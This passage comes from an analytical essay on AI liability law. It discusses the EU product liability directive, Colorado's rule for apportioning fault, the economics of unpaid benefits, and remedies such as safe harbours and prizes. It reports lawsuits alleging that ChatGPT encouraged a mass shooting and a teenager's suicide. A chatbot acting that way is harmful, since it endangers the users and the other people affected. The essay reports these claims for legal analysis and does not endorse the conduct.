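The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss, but not damage to property used only for work or the loss of any data used for work. A patient who only waits twenty minutes longer would therefore get nothing, while one whose illness worsens could claim if she proves that the model was defective and that the defect harmed her. A product can be defective because it "does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect". Courts must consider, among other things, reasonably foreseeable uses of the product and any ability it has to keep learning after release. A judge who knows about the injury might decide that patients were entitled to expect more safety than anyone had expected.

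The patient probably can't inspect the model herself. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose the evidence it has. If the company doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if she shows that one is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. The company can try to rebut either presumption.

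The European Union directive includes the development-risk defence but limits it in two ways. The standard is "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge", so the company's own ignorance isn't enough. The relevant period can also continue after release while the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through its ability to supply updates.

These details could decide the hospital case in which a records supplier recodes village addresses after release. If the company still controlled the model then, comparing waiting times would have revealed the problem, so the defence would probably fail if a court thought the model had become defective. The company also couldn't argue that the defect arose after release if the cause was its own software or a missing safety update within its control. It couldn't pay the patient less because the supplier was partly at fault, though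 national law might let it recover some of the money from the supplier.

EU member states can remove the defence for undiscoverable defects. They can keep existing laws that do so if they notify the European Commission by 9 December 2026. New laws must cover only specific categories of product, serve the public interest and go no further than necessary. A developer may therefore have to pay for an undiscoverable defect in one country but not in another.

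Patients usually have ten years from a product's release to start a claim, and up to 25 if the injury was slow to appear. A court could therefore have to decide in the late 2030s what anyone could have discovered about an AI model in 2026. Because the field moves so fast, hindsight could easily bias that decision.

### Colorado's rule for dividing fault

In the hiring studies, an employer used software that might have come from another firm, and participants had no settled view of who was at fault for the discrimination. Colorado courts will soon face this problem under the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026). The act applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027 in areas such as employment, housing, lending and health care. If someone sues under state anti-discrimination law over a decision that automated technology materially influenced, the court must decide how much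 of the fault lies with developers and how much with deployers.

Suppose a rejected job applicant proves that a screening program discriminated against her and wins $100,000. If the court puts 60% of the fault on the developer and 40% on the employer, and each pays only its own share, the developer owes $60,000. The act doesn't make each of them liable for the full amount, though other laws may. The developer owes nothing under this rule if the employer used the program in a way the developer hadn't intended, documented, advertised or agreed to.

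The act gives no formula for relative fault. Lima and colleagues' participants blamed the developer more when an AI gave a discriminatory reason, and the same tendency could influence how courts divide fault. The applicant has some protection, because the act creates no new way to assign part of the liability to the person who sues. Nguyen's mock jurors, by contrast, sometimes moved the machine's share of the fault to the victim.

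The hospital's scheduling model would probably fall outside the rule. The act excludes "routine scheduling" unless it materially affects people's access to a service, and twenty extra minutes in a waiting room may not do that. The rule also covers only discrimination, so a patient who sued over a physical injury would have to rely on other law.

### A US lawsuit about foresight

Foresight is central to a lawsuit over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. A woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting. In the path model's terms, OpenAI denies that it had either the ability or the duty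 to prevent the harm.

The outcome may depend heavily on how broadly the court describes the risk. A developer might be unable to predict one person's attack but able to predict that a few of its many users will discuss violence they are planning, so a narrow description favours OpenAI and a broad one favours the woman suing. Hindsight bias could make even one person's attack seem foreseeable, because someone who reads the conversations after the shooting knows which remarks mattered.

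Similar disputes are under way in California. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a father's claim that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to take his own life. The family's suit is one of 33 coordinated suits against the company. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the family, accuses OpenAI of negligence, so what the company should have foreseen may matter there too.

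### Why the law rarely pays for unrequested benefits

A developer can't sue people for payment because its product happened to help them. Economists call effects on other people externalities, which are negative if they harm and positive if they help. If a company paid for all the harm it caused and was paid for all the help, its profit would equal the total gain to society, and it would release only products worth releasing. The law generally enforces only the payments for harm.

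People usually can't charge for benefits that the recipients didn't request. *Private Production of Public Goods* (Porat, 2009) illustrates the drawback with a landowner who could put up a building for 15. It would be worth 10 to the owner and 10 to the neighbours, for a net gain of 5. But each neighbour hopes to benefit while others pay, so the owner can't collect the missing 5 and doesn't build. There are a few exceptions to the rule. For example, a doctor who treats an unconscious stranger can charge for it, and a co-owner who pays to protect shared property can generally recover part of the cost from the other owners.

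The law makes companies pay for the harm they cause but doesn't pay them for the benefits. One reason Porat gives is that without liability, a company that gained a little from an enormously harmful activity would have no reason to stop. When benefits go unpaid, some useful things don't get made, but nobody has a new reason to injure people.

The second reason concerns consent. If a company needed permission from each of 1,000 people it might injure, any one of them could block a valuable product or demand a fortune to agree. The law avoids this by letting the company go ahead and pay for the harm it does. A company that might help 1,000 people needs nobody's permission, and it may be enough if 500 of them agree to contribute. Porat admits that if nearly everyone refused to pay, the lost benefits could be just as serious.

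In *Negative Liability*, Dari-Mattiacci (2009) explains the asymmetry through intent, incentives and evidence. Porat summarises an earlier version of the incentives argument. If a negligence rule works perfectly, companies take care to avoid damages, so courts never have to order payment. A reward for benefits works only if someone pays it every time a company earns it, so it costs much more to run.

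Evidence of a benefit is also harder to get than evidence of harm. An injured patient knows what she lost and has one company to sue. A company that helped thousands of patients would have to find them and prove how much each had gained, and the patients would have good reason to understate it. Courts could also overestimate the gain. In the landowner's case, if the building were worth only 4 to the neighbours but a court valued it at 10, the owner might build it for the payment, even though its cost of 15 is more than it was worth to everyone together.

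An economics note, *Why Can't I Sue for Benefits?*, adds that people can easily extort money by threatening harm, for example by playing loud music at night until the neighbours pay them to stop. Threatening to withhold a benefit is harder. A homeowner might refuse to repaint a shabby house until the neighbours contribute, but this works only if the owner already wanted to repaint it. Liability for harm therefore prevents a more common kind of extortion.

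Porat would still make beneficiaries pay in some cases. They would owe their clear benefit or their share of the reasonable costs, whichever was lower. But he thinks this works badly when the benefits are small, vary from person to person and reach many people. He also sees less need for it when the benefits would arise anyway. The village patients' shorter waits meet all these conditions, so the patients would probably owe the software company nothing even under Porat's reform.

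These reasons would hold even if judges were unbiased and beneficiaries were willing to give credit, so the law's asymmetry is poor evidence that legislators share the public's tendency to blame more than it praises.

Whether an effect counts as a harm or a benefit can also depend on what people treat as normal. *Mirrored Externalities* gives the example of immunisation. Getting immunised benefits other people by reducing the spread of disease, so refusing must expose them to more of it. Similarly, if village patients had waited too long for years, shorter waits could look like the end of an injustice rather than a gift from the company.

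### Do prices already reward developers?

The main objection to paying developers for benefits is that customers already do. The hospital pays for the scheduling software because it saves money, and the company can charge more if the savings are larger. Porat makes a similar point about a shopping mall, whose owner may earn enough from customers to build it without payment from the neighbours who also benefit. Patents also let inventors charge people who would otherwise use their ideas for free.

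The objection is convincing for benefits to paying customers but weaker for helpful side effects, which often reach people who buy nothing from the developer. The hospital might pay extra for software that shortens waits, but only if it notices the improvement and cares about it. Even customers may gain far more than they pay. In *Negative Liability*, an essay with the same title as Dari-Mattiacci's article, Hanson (1996) calls positive externalities "arguably a larger effect" than the mostly negative ones, such as theft and accidents, that most law addresses. If that is true of AI, developers may have too little reason to release some useful products.

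### A worked example

Suppose a developer would earn a profit of 10 from a new AI system before it pays any damages. The system would also cause expected harm of 30 to other people and give others benefits of 40 that the developer isn't paid for. Society gains 10 + 40 − 30 = 20, so releasing the system is worthwhile.

Under strict liability, the developer earns 10, pays 30 and loses 20, so it keeps the system off the market. Under negligence, a developer that takes reasonable care owes nothing if the courts judge it correctly, so it earns 10 and releases the system. But if courts wrongly find it careless in a share q of the harm, its expected result is

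10 − 30q

which is positive only if q is below one third. If the developer expects more mistakes than that, it won't release a product that would have been good for society. The experiments on hindsight bias show which way courts may err, but they don't reveal how often real courts wrongly find an AI developer careless.

Now suppose the unpaid benefit is only 5. Society loses 15, but a careful developer still earns 10 under negligence and releases the system.

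| Expected result | Unpaid benefit of 40 | Unpaid benefit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Society | 20 | −15 |
| Developer under strict liability | −20 | −20 |
| Careful developer under negligence, with accurate courts | 10 | 10 |
| Careful developer under negligence, with courts wrong half the time | −5 | −5 |

The developer's results are the same in both columns because it never receives the unpaid benefit. Strict liability stops both the bad release and the good one, while accurate negligence allows both. In the second column, biased courts help society by discouraging a harmful product. Removing bias from the courts is therefore not enough to make developers release the right products.

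With a development-risk defence, the developer pays only for harm that someone could have discovered in advance. The developer would release the system if the defence covered more than two thirds of the expected harm, because it would then expect to pay less than 10.

Prices could solve the problem in the first column. If the developer could charge for at least half of the benefit of 40, it would earn at least 20 more, enough to break even under strict liability. A court could also ask whether releasing the system was reasonable, counting the benefits to everyone. It would then find the first release reasonable, because the benefits of 50 exceed the harm of 30, and the second unreasonable, because the benefits are only 15. But negligence cases usually concern a particular precaution that the company failed to take, and a judge would have trouble estimating a product's total benefit to society.

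### Remedies for biased judgments of foresight

Legislators who distrust judgments of foresight can adopt strict liability without a development-risk defence. Judges and jurors would then not have to decide what a developer should have foreseen, so they could not get it wrong. This would also prevent mistakes in the developer's favour, such as those Awad and colleagues warn of when juries judge cars that share control with a human driver. Evidence about bias supports this part of the case for strict liability.

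Other arguments for strict liability would hold even if judges were perfectly fair. Victims get compensation without having to prove carelessness, and developers have a reason to look for dangers that no court would have expected them to find. *Laws and Norms* reports an experiment in which participants chose between actions that earned them money but could cost strangers money. Liability rules made participants more considerate, and strict liability seemed to have a larger effect than negligence.

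The best argument against strict liability is that it can keep valuable products off the market, as the worked example shows. The economist Luigi Franzoni adds that when risks are scientifically uncertain, negligence is better if harms are correlated and there are many victims, as with a design defect that affects every copy of a product. Strict liability puts all of the uncertain loss on one firm, while negligence leaves it spread among the victims. This argument may apply to AI, because a flaw in a model used by thousands of hospitals could harm patients in all of them at once. Franzoni favours strict liability when harms are unrelated and victims dislike uncertainty at least as much as the firm does.

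A less drastic remedy is to keep the negligence rule but judge care by records made before the harm. This remedy has the most direct support from research on bias. Kneer and Skoczeń tested three ways to reduce the influence of the outcome and found that an expert's earlier estimate of the risk worked best. Dated test results could give courts similar information. Colorado now requires developers of the systems covered by its act to tell deployers about known risks and to keep compliance records, including version numbers and change logs, for at least three years.

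Developers may keep fewer records if they expect those records to count against them. A company that has looked for fewer risks can also more easily meet a duty to disclose the ones it knows about. Colorado's new law drops the impact assessments that its previous law required, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The European directive penalises companies that withhold relevant evidence, but a company that never ran a test has no results to disclose. Records are therefore a better safeguard if the law also requires testing, or if outside experts carry out the tests.

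A safe harbour goes further by protecting developers that follow a set list of precautions. Colorado's previous law (Colorado General Assembly, 2024) contained a weak version. It required developers to use reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination. If the attorney general sued a developer that had met the act's requirements, the court would presume that the developer had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Under the new act, compliance is no defence to breaking other laws.

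Safe harbours are attractive because legislators choose the precautions before they know which product will do harm. If a safe harbour reduces the share of wrong findings in the worked example from one half to one quarter, the developer's expected result rises from −5 to 2.5, and the developer releases the system. The argument for safe harbours relies partly on evidence of bias, but developers would value predictable rules even if judges were fair. However, a list of precautions for AI may soon be out of date, and developers have little reason to do more than it requires. The same protection would also encourage the harmful release when the unpaid benefit is only 5.

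### Insurance, subsidies and prizes

Insurance makes the cost of being judged at fault easier to bear, though it doesn't make those judgments fairer. Suppose a developer expects a profit of 40 and has a 1% chance of owing 3,000. Its expected gain is 10, but it may be unwilling to take the risk, and if it went bankrupt, the victims might get very little. An insurer that charged 32 to cover the liability would leave the developer with a guaranteed profit of 8 and pay any victims in full. Colorado's act permits such insurance, although it voids contracts that make a developer or deployer cover damages for the other's discrimination.

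A company with full insurance has less reason to be careful, unless the insurer checks its precautions and charges careless companies more. A flaw in a widely used model could also produce so many claims at once that the insurer couldn't pay them all. Insurance can't help the developer in the worked example, because an insurer that expects to pay 30 must charge at least 30, which is three times the developer's profit. If courts were biased, premiums would rise to cover their mistakes, so all insured developers would share the cost.

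Only subsidies and prizes address the unpaid benefit. Under strict liability, a payment equal to the benefit makes the developer's net gain the same as society's: 10 − 30 + 40 = 20 in the first case and 10 − 30 + 5 = −15 in the second. The developer would then release the first system and hold back the second. Under negligence, the same payment would leave a careful developer with 10 + 5 = 15 in the second case, making the harmful release even more profitable. Subsidies for benefits therefore work best when developers also pay for harm.

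A government can pay a subsidy in advance for benefits it expects, or a prize afterwards for benefits that occurred. A prize could reward unforeseen benefits, much as strict liability requires payment for unforeseen harm. Prizes might encourage developers to release products whose benefits are hard to predict, if developers expected them to be reasonably common.

The case for these payments comes from economics, since people's reluctance to praise Knobe's chairman doesn't prove that developers earn too little from the good they do. The case against them is that officials would have to measure the benefits, would face lobbying from companies that exaggerate them, and might spend public money on improvements that were coming anyway. In the hospital case, a prize for shorter village waits would also have to subtract any extra waiting by the patients who moved into the double-booked slots. If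 that equaled the time saved in the villages, the company would have earned nothing.
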